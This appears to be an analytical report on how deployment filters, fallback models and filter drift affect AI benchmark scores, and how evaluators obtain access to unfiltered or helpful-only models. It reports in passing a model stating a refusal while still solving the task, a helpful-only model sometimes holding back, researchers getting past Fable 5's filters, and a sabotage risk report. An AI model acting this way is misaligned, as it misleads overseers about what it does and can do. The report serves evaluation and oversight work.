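Filter settings matter even more in a test of whether a model refuses, because a block can be scored as a correct refusal. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. A model does well by answering the harmless prompts and refusing the unsafe ones. A filter that blocks both kinds would raise the score on unsafe prompts and lower it on harmless ones, even if the model never received any of them.

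Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* presents results from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard for 81 models on 450 prompts. The lab reports that HELM ran the prompts without a system prompt, but doesn't give the providers' safety settings. The data contain 36,450 responses (81 × 450), so every model has a result for every prompt. Any response blocked by a filter must therefore be recorded as correct or incorrect.

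The lab then uses these results to estimate a single number for each model:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the probability that a model handles a prompt correctly, θ measures how good the model is at this test, and z measures how hard the prompt is. The function σ turns the difference between θ and z into a number between 0 and 1. If a provider's filter blocked some of the prompts, its effect would become part of θ, and a reader would mistake it for a property of the model. That would be misleading when comparing how developers trained their models, though fine when comparing services.

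HELM has handled this better in the past, when it listed Gemini 1.5 Pro both with Google's default safety settings and with "BLOCK_NONE", so readers could see the effect of the filter. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has also separated bare models from AI systems that include guardrails. That distinction is useful, but a production API with fixed filters belongs with the systems that include guardrails, even if the evaluator added none.

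Reporting standards already cover some of this information. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to identify the version they tested, explain how it relates to the released model and describe the safeguards in place during testing. The International Network advises recording whether safeguards were on or off, but this isn't specific enough for a system with a fallback. Both of Fable 5.1's SRE Bench scores come from a run with its safeguards on, so that record wouldn't distinguish them.

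### A disclosure record for Fable 5.1

The record below uses Vals AI's results of 1 September 2026 for the two benchmarks with published fallback counts. "Not given" means the detail is missing from Vals AI's results page for the model.

| Item | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Exact API identifier | Not given | Not given |
| Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic |
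| Date of results | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Harness and version | Not given | Not given |
| Effort and temperature | Maximum; 1.0 | Maximum; 1.0 |
| Output limit | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Account exemptions | Not given | Not given |
| Fallback models | Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, server-side | Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, server-side |
| Fallback-assisted attempts | 23 of 267 (8.6%) | 195 of 262 (74.4%) |
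| Blocks that no fallback answered | Not given | Not given |
| Main scoring rule | Accept fallback answers | Accept fallback answers |
| Score under that rule | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with assisted attempts counted as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |

The most important omission for interpreting the counts of blocked tasks is whether the account had any filter exemptions. Blocks on three quarters of SRE Bench suggest that the account had the ordinary cyber filter, but readers shouldn't have to infer this from the result. An account with a partial exemption could have far fewer blocks on the same tasks.

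It would also help to know how many blocked requests no fallback model answered. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have their own filters, so all three models could block the same request. Such an attempt probably counts as a failure in both of Vals AI's scores, so the difference between them wouldn't reveal it. If SRE Bench had 10 such attempts in addition to the 195 assisted tasks, the upper bound on Fable 5.1's own ability would rise from 85.1% to 88.9%.

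Most of the remaining gaps are easy to fill. A harness can automatically log its version, the model identifier and the safety settings, and count the blocks as it runs. Whoever arranged the access can describe any account exemptions in a sentence.

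## Scores that change when only the filter changes

A disclosure record describes one run on one date. The provider can retrain a filter the next week and keep the model's name, so a second run of the same benchmark tests a different system. Because of this filter drift, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* called any score measured through Fable 5's classifiers "a moving target". In its first two months, Fable 5 had at least three sets of filters: the launch set, a stricter cyber filter from 1 July and a narrower biology filter from 7 August.

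### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US export controls required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Scientific American covered the shutdown in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*.

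The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts.

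The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after.

Anthropic announced new safeguards but described no change to the model itself. It warned of extra blocks on harmless coding and debugging, so evaluators could test the prediction that coding scores would fall while scores on non-coding tasks stayed about the same.

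### Mercor's scores before and after

Mercor, which builds benchmarks and datasets with a network of professionals, tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return. One of its benchmarks, APEX-SWE, has 200 software tasks. Half are integration tasks, in which an agent builds a working system out of several services, such as an online shop and a customer database (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026).

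The other half are observability tasks, in which an agent has to find and fix a fault in an existing program. It gets no failing test to start from. It searches 500 to 1,000 lines of normal log entries for the 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms, reads the developers' chat, and traces the cause through the source code. Each model gets three one-hour attempts at every task, and its score is the average pass rate.

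The June figures for APEX-SWE come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), and the rest from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Benchmark | Original release | After the return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 points |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 points |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 points |
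| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 points |

Each half of APEX-SWE had 300 attempts, so these percentages correspond to a drop from 209 to 151 passes in observability and from 184 to 178 in integration. Observability accounts for 58 of the 64 lost passes.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, where a cyber filter has little to flag. Fable 5 solved 246 of the benchmark's 480 tasks before the withdrawal and 243 after it. These totals apparently count any task solved in at least one of four runs.

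Mercor called the new classifier "the biggest change" and attributed the lost points to the added safeguards. It didn't publish the number of blocks.

### Whether the filter caused the drop

The overall fall of 10.7 points is probably not due to chance. Mercor gave the June score a margin of plus or minus 6.2 points. If the later score has a similar margin, the margin on the difference is about 8.8 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because both runs used the same tasks. It is less certain that the integration score did not fall. Each half has only 100 tasks, so the margin on integration's 2-point change is roughly 12 points, and the true loss could be substantial.

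The pattern fits what Anthropic predicted. If Anthropic had weakened the model generally, such as by compressing its weights to save money, scores on banking and legal work would probably have fallen too. Observability tasks also resemble what the new classifier targets. Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis as benign, but an agent searching unfamiliar source code for a fault behaves much like one searching for a vulnerability. Integration tasks contain more security vocabulary, such as passwords, access tokens and permission policies, but their scores changed little. This would make sense if the classifier responds more to the activity than to the words.

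The size of the drop is harder to explain. The share of attempts that the filter must have affected is:

share affected = drop in score / average loss on an affected attempt

The average loss depends on what happened after a block. Opus 4.8 scored 26 points below Fable 5 on observability in June, and its overall score implies a gap of about 14 points on integration.

| Effect of a block | Observability attempts affected | Integration attempts affected |
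|---|---|---|
| Turned a certain pass into a failure | 19% | 2% |
| Turned an average attempt into a failure | 28% | 3% |
| Replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 at its usual success rate | 74% | 14% |

A share of 28% is believable, since Fable 5's filters fired in 20.9% of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench trials before the stricter classifier was introduced. A share of 74% would be extraordinarily high for routine debugging. Vals AI later saw about that share with Fable 5.1 on the reverse-engineering tasks of SRE Bench.

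Mercor doesn't say whether its harness turned the fallback on. If the fallback was off, the filter could easily explain the whole drop. If it was on, the classifier must have been very broad, or switching models partway through a task hurt performance further, or something besides the filter lowered the score.

Mercor ran its June tests before the launch, perhaps with different filters from the ones customers got on 9 June. If its early account had lighter filters, the comparison includes the effect of the launch filters as well as that of the July classifier.

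Mercor's settings may also have changed. In June, Mercor reported that Fable 5 scored 45.0% on APEX-Agents, using 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps per run. After the return, Mercor reported that the original version scored 43.6%, using 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps. Mercor may have rerun the original version before the suspension, or changed how it counted. The June figures for APEX-SWE are the same in both accounts, which is mildly reassuring.

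The one-hour limit is another possible cause, because a slower service would leave more long investigations unfinished. Endor Labs saw a record number of timeouts when it tested Fable 5 in June, so the model's speed could matter. A control model might have revealed a problem like this, but Mercor quotes the same 45.3% for Opus 4.8 before and after, which suggests it reused the old result.

Users also complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse at coding. These complaints add little evidence, because Anthropic had just told users to expect more blocks.

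The new classifier probably caused much of the drop, but Mercor's figures can't show how much. Block logs for each task would help most. If the filter fired on fewer than 58 of the 300 observability attempts, it can't account for all 58 lost passes. If it fired on many more, Mercor could compare the unflagged attempts with June's attempts at the same tasks. The pass rates should roughly match if the filter caused the drop.

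The best test would be to run the same weights without the cyber filter, in the harness Mercor used after the return. An observability score near 70% would suggest that the filter caused the change, while a score near 50% would suggest another cause. If Mercor kept its June transcripts, it could also resend them to the new system, cut off at various turns, and count the blocks. This would take fairly little effort and show whether the new classifier stops work that the old one let through.

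### Capability trends and replication

Filter drift can change whether a new model appears better or worse than its predecessor. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, a later leaderboard, gives Fable 5.1 scores of 68.1% on integration and 59.0% on observability, for an average of about 63.6%. That is nearly 9 points higher than Fable 5 scored after its return, but 2 points lower than it scored in June. Anyone who charts one point per model has to choose between the two Fable 5 scores.

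The scoring may also have changed. The leaderboard gives Fable 5 an observability score of 54.2%, which matches neither earlier result. No whole number of passes in 300 attempts gives 54.2%, so Mercor must have changed the attempts, the tasks or the calculation. The leaderboard also describes a judge model that grades answers against written criteria, whereas Kottamasu and colleagues used only automated tests for their rankings.

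Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Claude Opus 5 scores 63.5% on observability, higher than Fable 5.1, but 64.0% on integration, lower than Fable 5.1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's cyber filter triggers fallbacks less often than Fable 5's did. Opus 5 may be better at debugging, or its filter may interrupt it less.

Scores can also rise because a provider loosens a filter. After Anthropic's August update, a model's score on a biology benchmark could rise even though its weights had not changed. By then Anthropic was also sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which could improve the answers to questions the filter still blocked. In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

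A laboratory that ran APEX-SWE in July to replicate the June score of 65.5%, and got 55%, might have spent weeks looking for a fault in its harness. It couldn't have bought access to the June system to check. Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* (2026) quotes the 65.5% score "as of June 2026", which is accurate but helps only readers who know that the filter changed in July.

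Scores can also change because evaluators revise their benchmarks, and those changes shouldn't be attributed to a filter. Mercor (2026) revised the tasks, tools and grading of APEX-Agents in September. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on the new version, which isn't comparable with Fable 5's 43.6% on the old one. Mercor marked the revision with a new version number, APEX-Agents 1.1, but evaluators may learn about a filter update only if the provider announces it.

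### A reference set to rerun with every evaluation

Evaluators can detect much of this drift by rerunning a fixed set of items alongside every benchmark. The set needs items that vary in how closely they resemble the content the filters target.

| Group | Examples | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated items | History questions, spreadsheet work | General changes in the model or service |
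| 100 harmless items near a target | Debugging from logs, school biology | New false positives |
| 200 borderline items | Finding a simple flaw in source code, interpreting a genetic variant | Small changes in a filter's threshold or rules |

The borderline group is the largest because small filter adjustments are most likely to affect it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic sorts cyber prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Prompts near these boundaries are good candidates for the group. Clearly prohibited requests are less useful because a filter should block them before and after nearly any update, and sending them could get the account flagged.

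The test should include some recorded agent conversations, cut off at a fixed turn. If the agent starts over each time, it may open different files, and the evaluator can't tell whether a change in score came from the filter or from the agent's route. Resending a recorded conversation gives the filter the same input each time. The evaluator should still run a few complete tasks, because a recording can't show how often a new run will reach a blocked step.

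The account, the order of the items and the fallback setting should also stay the same. As a control, evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, with fixed weights and software. If the control model's accuracy varies more than usual, the harness, the tools or the grader has probably changed. A control model behind another company's API is less useful because that company's filters can change too.

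The analysis should compare the same items across dates. Suppose 16 of the 200 borderline items change status between June and July, 14 from allowed to blocked and two from blocked to allowed. If the system had not changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The overall block rate would have risen by just 6 points, which an evaluator comparing only the totals could easily dismiss as noise.

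The evaluator should report the change in block rate separately from the change in accuracy on unblocked items. A stricter filter can change that accuracy by changing which items remain. Suppose a model solves 36 of 40 debugging tasks and 30 of 60 harder tasks, for 66% overall. A new filter blocks 30 of the debugging tasks, of which the model would have solved 27. The model now solves 39 of the remaining 70, so its accuracy on unblocked items falls to 56% although it is as good as before. Comparing only the 70 items unblocked in both runs removes this effect, since accuracy on them is 56% both times.

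| Block rate on the reference set | Accuracy on items unblocked both times | Control model's accuracy | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The filter |
| Same | Changed | Same | The tested model, its settings or a hidden safeguard |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The harness, tools or grader |
| Changed | Changed | Same | The filter and something else on the provider's side |

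Besides the disclosure record, the evaluator should log the date of every request. A biology benchmark run from 5 to 10 August would have tested Fable 5 under two filters. With dated logs, the evaluator could score the two parts separately. Running the reference set at both the start and end of a long benchmark would also help catch an update the provider never announced.

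## How evaluators get access to the model without its filters

The most direct way to find out whether a filter lowered a score is to run the same weights without it. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model. Developers can give access in several ways, each of which removes a different layer of protection. A checkpoint, also called a snapshot, is a copy of the model saved during training.

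| Route | What the developer removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Test account with filters off | Some or all deployment filters | Trained refusals, and any filter the exemption doesn't cover |
| Vetted-user programme | Filters on the approved subjects | Trained refusals, other filters and conditions on use |
| Early checkpoint | Nothing, unless the developer also turns filters off | Whatever refusal training the checkpoint has had |
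| Helpful-only model | Most trained refusals | Occasional refusals or weak effort, and any filters still on |
| Testing inside the developer | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer's control over what outsiders learn |

Developers can combine these routes, for example by giving an evaluator an early checkpoint with its filters off.

Developers can give evaluators access to a model without its filters and still not reveal how the model works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes checkpoints, helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" access adds full use of the model's activations and more control over further training.

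Deeper access can make a test more precise. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who estimates this from 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With grey-box access to log-probabilities, which give the model's chance of writing each possible next token, the evaluator can read the 70% from a single request. This works only if the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may reason differently each time.

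Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. An evaluator could use fine-tuning to train the model to stop refusing requests if the developer has no helpful-only version.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports that both companies relaxed "some model-external safeguards" that would have interfered with the tests, and calls this common practice in tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't name these safeguards in its description of the method. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, so evaluators can face fewer filters than ordinary customers even when they use the same interface.

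Some of the tests would have been hard to interpret with all the filters on. One group of tests measured how well the models' training held up against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The Claude models did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. If a filter had blocked the jailbreaks first, the scorer could have wrongly attributed the result to Claude's training.

With safety filters turned off, the models could still refuse to answer for other reasons. In tests of whether they made up facts, the Claude models declined as much as 70% of the time, which OpenAI attributes to their awareness of their own uncertainty.

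OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between its models and Anthropic's because each company knew its own models better. Also, some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had looked for weaknesses in specific models and then tried the same prompts on other models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

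This access depends on the developer's goodwill. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools for allegedly breaching its terms of service earlier in the month the results came out. An independent evaluator planning to publish a critical result might reasonably worry about losing access too.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

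SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had turned off the API's biology filter for these checkpoints, and SecureBio saw no content-filter blocks on ABC-Bench, its set of biosecurity tasks for agents. The model's own refusals depended heavily on the task. The table gives results for the later checkpoint.

| Test | What it covers | Refusals |
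|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology laboratories | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on especially worrying viruses | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 4.9% |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | Designing DNA fragments that get past safety checks | 23%, including partial refusals |
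| ABLE, planning task | Planning a dual-use protein design project | A refusal statement in every run |

Turning the filter off was therefore enough for the first three tests and nearly enough for the fourth. It wasn't enough for the protein design tasks in ABLE, where SecureBio says high refusal rates left too few ordinary runs to support firm conclusions.

The model didn't always stop working after it said it was refusing. Sometimes it declined, proposed a safer alternative, and then gave suggestions that also solved the original task. In the screening evasion task, it typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused. SecureBio reported ABC-Bench scores in two ways, one counting refusals as zero and the other leaving them out. Both methods exclude ability the model showed after refusing.

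Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and states a refusal in 23 of them. It passes 40 of the other 77, and in 8 of the 23 it keeps working after refusing and produces work that would pass if graded. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 40%, and excluding them gives 52%. But the agent completed the task 48 times, so the lower bound on its ability is 48%. The upper bound is 63%, which assumes it could also have completed the other 15 attempts it refused.

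The filter setting also limited comparisons with older models. On BioTIER, the checkpoint refused fewer hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4 was tested with safety classifiers on. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse once released. On the Human Pathogen test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the checkpoint after SecureBio excluded refusals. But GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 more than 90%, so their higher scores may reflect which questions they answered.

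### Vetted-user programmes

Programmes for vetted users can remove filters for much longer than a test account does, but they mainly serve people who want to use the model rather than test it. Anthropic describes its planned biology programme for Mythos 5 as one for vetted users with "targeted beneficial use cases". A vaccine researcher easily fits that description, but an evaluator measuring how much the model helps with a weapon might not, even though the test could be just as beneficial.

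Anthropic arranged for outsiders to test Mythos 5 before its release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent organisations couldn't evaluate the model because it wasn't yet public, which was true of companies that run public leaderboards but not of all outsiders. Anthropic says its external evaluators may receive model versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

A partner with access to Mythos 5 for security work could in principle run a benchmark on it. The result would apply to the model with that partner's filter exemptions, and the partner could publish it only if the terms of access allowed.

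### Early checkpoints and short deadlines

With access to an early checkpoint, outsiders can test a model before anyone can misuse it and while the developer can still change its plans. The UK AI Security Institute has tested early checkpoints for this reason. Testing time can be very short. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

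In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts, but they usually can't design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. These limits matter more for a checkpoint with unfamiliar behaviour, because a low score may come from a fault in the harness. UK AISI found many such faults when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts, and an evaluator with a few days might not have time to look for them.

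During a longer test, the developer keeps training the model, so the version it releases may differ a lot from the one the evaluator received. Further training could improve the model's abilities or change how often it refuses, so a score from an early checkpoint could be too low or too high for the final model.

An evaluator can limit this problem by saving part of the budget to test the release candidate. If rerunning 50 of the original tasks gives similar results, the earlier results become much more credible. Both runs need the same filter settings, because otherwise a new block by a filter could look like a loss of ability.

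### The two versions of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's biology tests

A helpful-only model addresses the refusals that remain after the filters are gone. Anthropic divided its Mythos 5 tests between such a version and the final model as follows:

| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Experts probing the model for help with biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Trials of how much the model helped teams or individual scientists plan an attack | Earlier helpful-only version |
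| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 |
| Exercise in which biologists designed defences for crops | Final Mythos 5 |

The helpful-only version comes from an earlier stage of training than the final model and is less likely to refuse. Anthropic calls it representative and expected its dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar" to those of the final model, but didn't compare their performance directly. The helpful-only version still showed signs of refusing or holding back in a small share of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this had no significant effect on its conclusions.

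That may well be right, but the missing comparison matters because one of the conclusions was close. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its capability threshold for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. That judgment was based partly on the expert probing and the biological planning trial, which both mostly used the earlier version. If that version was weaker than the final model, or sometimes held back, these tests understated the risk.

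A similar error would have mattered less for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold and applies the matching protections.

The strongest piece of evidence on novel weapons came from the crop exercise, which used the final model and paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The exercise avoided the refusal problem by asking for a defence, which needs much of the same skill as an attack but gives the model less reason to decline.

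Anthropic could have checked fairly easily whether the two versions were similar by giving both the same difficult but harmless biology tasks, which neither should refuse. Similar scores would suggest that the extra training had changed little. Hazardous tasks would be less useful, because a lower score for the final model could come from either refusals or lost ability.

### Government testing and document reviews

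The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed in May 2026.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can test them thoroughly. This strongly suggests that developers consider such access workable. The announcement doesn't say how often they supplied a helpful-only version rather than just turning off filters, a difference that can greatly affect results on tasks like those in ABLE.

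The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no private company can copy, including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. A government team could therefore use attack scenarios too sensitive to give to a benchmark company. But the more a test depends on secret material, the less of it the public can check. NIST's announcement gives the number of completed evaluations but not the models' names or scores.

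METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran tests for the Mythos 5 system card. Anthropic says the results agreed with its view that the model wasn't close to replacing its senior researchers. METR also reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic published the review alongside the report.

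An outsider who reviews the developer's documents can find weak reasoning or a missing test. They can also learn whether the developer ran its tests with the filters on, which a score alone may not show. However, a reviewer who can't run the model has to rely on the developer's results.

Developers can share even less than that. In one case Charnock and colleagues describe, OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. This gave METR some assurance, since a false statement could embarrass OpenAI later. But METR couldn't tell from the attestation whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to reveal a contradiction.

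Most of Anthropic's testing happens inside the company. Its staff can choose any checkpoint, turn off any filter and repeat a test after fixing a fault, so they can usually measure ability better than an outsider with a week of API access. But they have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to sell the model. An outsider can reduce this problem by running even a small part of the same tests on the same version.

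Replication is harder for everyone else. Once a developer closes a test account or deletes a checkpoint, nobody can repeat the run. An outsider who tries the same tasks on the released model may get a different score because that model has had more training or has new refusals or filters. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access to the same model even after newer versions replace it. They also argue that outside access makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

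### ARC Prize and the 30-day retention rule

Evaluators also have confidential material to protect. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, keeps some of its questions private. If these leak into training data, later models may score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Anthropic would have kept the foundation's test questions for 30 days under its retention rule for Fable 5 traffic. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests under that rule, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld private prompts.

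A test account without filters wouldn't solve this problem if Anthropic still kept the questions. Removing the retention rule would also weaken Anthropic's monitoring for attacks. That risk seems small for one known organisation posing abstract puzzles, but it would be much larger for an account that could ask an unfiltered model about pathogens.

Secure enclaves, such as the trusted execution environments described earlier, might eventually let evaluators test a model without revealing their questions to the developer or seeing the developer's weights. The questions and weights would both be loaded into the enclave, and only the agreed results would leave. Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

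### Security reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to limit who gets an unfiltered model. A dishonest evaluator, or a criminal who stole an honest evaluator's password, could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Access to the classifiers would let testers learn how to get past them, and if their findings leaked, attackers could use them to defeat the filters on the public model. An outsider with access to log-probabilities might work out commercially valuable details such as the model's size.

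Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks routinely. They suggest these controls, among others:

| Risk | Possible control |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Testing through an API or at the developer's offices, so the weights stay on its servers |
| A stolen or forgotten account | Temporary accounts that close automatically |
| Misuse by an evaluator | Personnel checks, limited permissions and records of activity |
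| A leak of commercial secrets | Confidentiality agreements and secure document rooms |

These controls address most of the objection to black-box testing, because an evaluator who sends 500 questions to a helpful-only model through a temporary account never gets access to the weights. The controls are less convincing for white-box access, where the evaluator sees much more of the model. They also take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may lack people with the right experience.

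Logging evaluators' activity can conflict with their wish for secrecy. A log limited to account names, times and request counts keeps their questions private, but it may not reveal that someone has asked for help with a real attack. To detect that, the developer or a third party would probably have to read at least some requests. For the most dangerous models, a secure room with supervised staff may be a better compromise than full logging or none.

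Security concerns don't fully justify letting developers choose their own evaluators. Developers have good reason to reject careless organisations, but they could also reject organisations for being critical, and outsiders might be unable to tell the difference. Published criteria for access would help, particularly if they covered security, expertise and conflicts of interest separately.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

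Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the chapter. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model versions with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model "if it exists".

Because of the last condition, a company may have to share a helpful-only model it has already made, but the wording doesn't require it to make one. The Code does require testing to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and it calls for engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower estimates of ability. A company without a helpful-only model would therefore still have to deal with refusals in some way.

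Under the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the "model" in a risk assessment generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards as well as widely used ones. A signatory that tested only its filtered public product would have trouble meeting that definition.

The Code also addresses several practical complaints from outside evaluators:

| Subject | Commitment in the Code |
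|---|---|
| Time | At least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods |
| Outside testing | Required, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company |
| Private questions | No storing or analysing of test inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission |

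SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, less than a third of the suggested time. The rule on private questions would have met ARC Prize's main concern, but it applies to outside evaluations done for the Code's risk assessments, and probably not to a general reasoning benchmark run through a customer account.

The Code still leaves companies a lot of room because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from black-box with little information to white-box with comprehensive information. A standard description would make disputes easier to settle, because a company that says it gave evaluators access can currently mean anything from a filtered API to the model's internals.

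The Code doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results. Companies publish summaries if they're needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove details to protect their safeguards or commercial secrets. They can also show that a test is reproducible by securely giving its data and code to the EU's AI Office, so the Office may be able to check results that other researchers can't.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to sign. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. The European Commission itself can also request access to models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

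### What the US companies have promised

The main recent US commitments are much less specific about access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary commitments signed by six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

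The companies agreed to internal risk reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and board reviews of the auditors' reports, according to *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh because the agreement includes outside auditors, although the companies hire them.

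In December the companies accepted dates for these promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the following:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |

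None of these items gives the auditor a right to a model without filters, a helpful-only version or a minimum testing period. Stan adds that the auditors have no set deadline. An auditor could do useful work on a company's procedures without this access. But an auditor who has to verify a capability score would need the contract to specify the model version, the filters that will be turned off and the number of testing days.

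## Which risk questions need the model and which need the deployed system

An auditor negotiating access to a model has to decide which version to ask for. The choice depends on who might cause the harm, because a deployment filter only affects people whose requests pass through it. Someone who steals the weights never uses the production API, so a block rate measured there doesn't measure what the thief could do.

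| Risk question | Filters the person would face | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What could someone do with stolen weights? | None | A helpful-only model, with good tools and further training |
| What could go wrong when the developer uses the model itself? | Often fewer than customers face, or different ones | The unsafeguarded model, plus the company's internal controls |
| What could vetted users do without filters? | Only those their exemption leaves on | The unsafeguarded model |
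| What could happen after an open release? | None that a user can't remove | The model after training to remove its refusals |
| How could the public misuse the product? | All of them | The unsafeguarded model's capability, plus attempts to get past the safeguards |
| How useful is the product to ordinary customers? | All of them | The deployed system, with the customer's fallback setting |

### Where the filters don't apply

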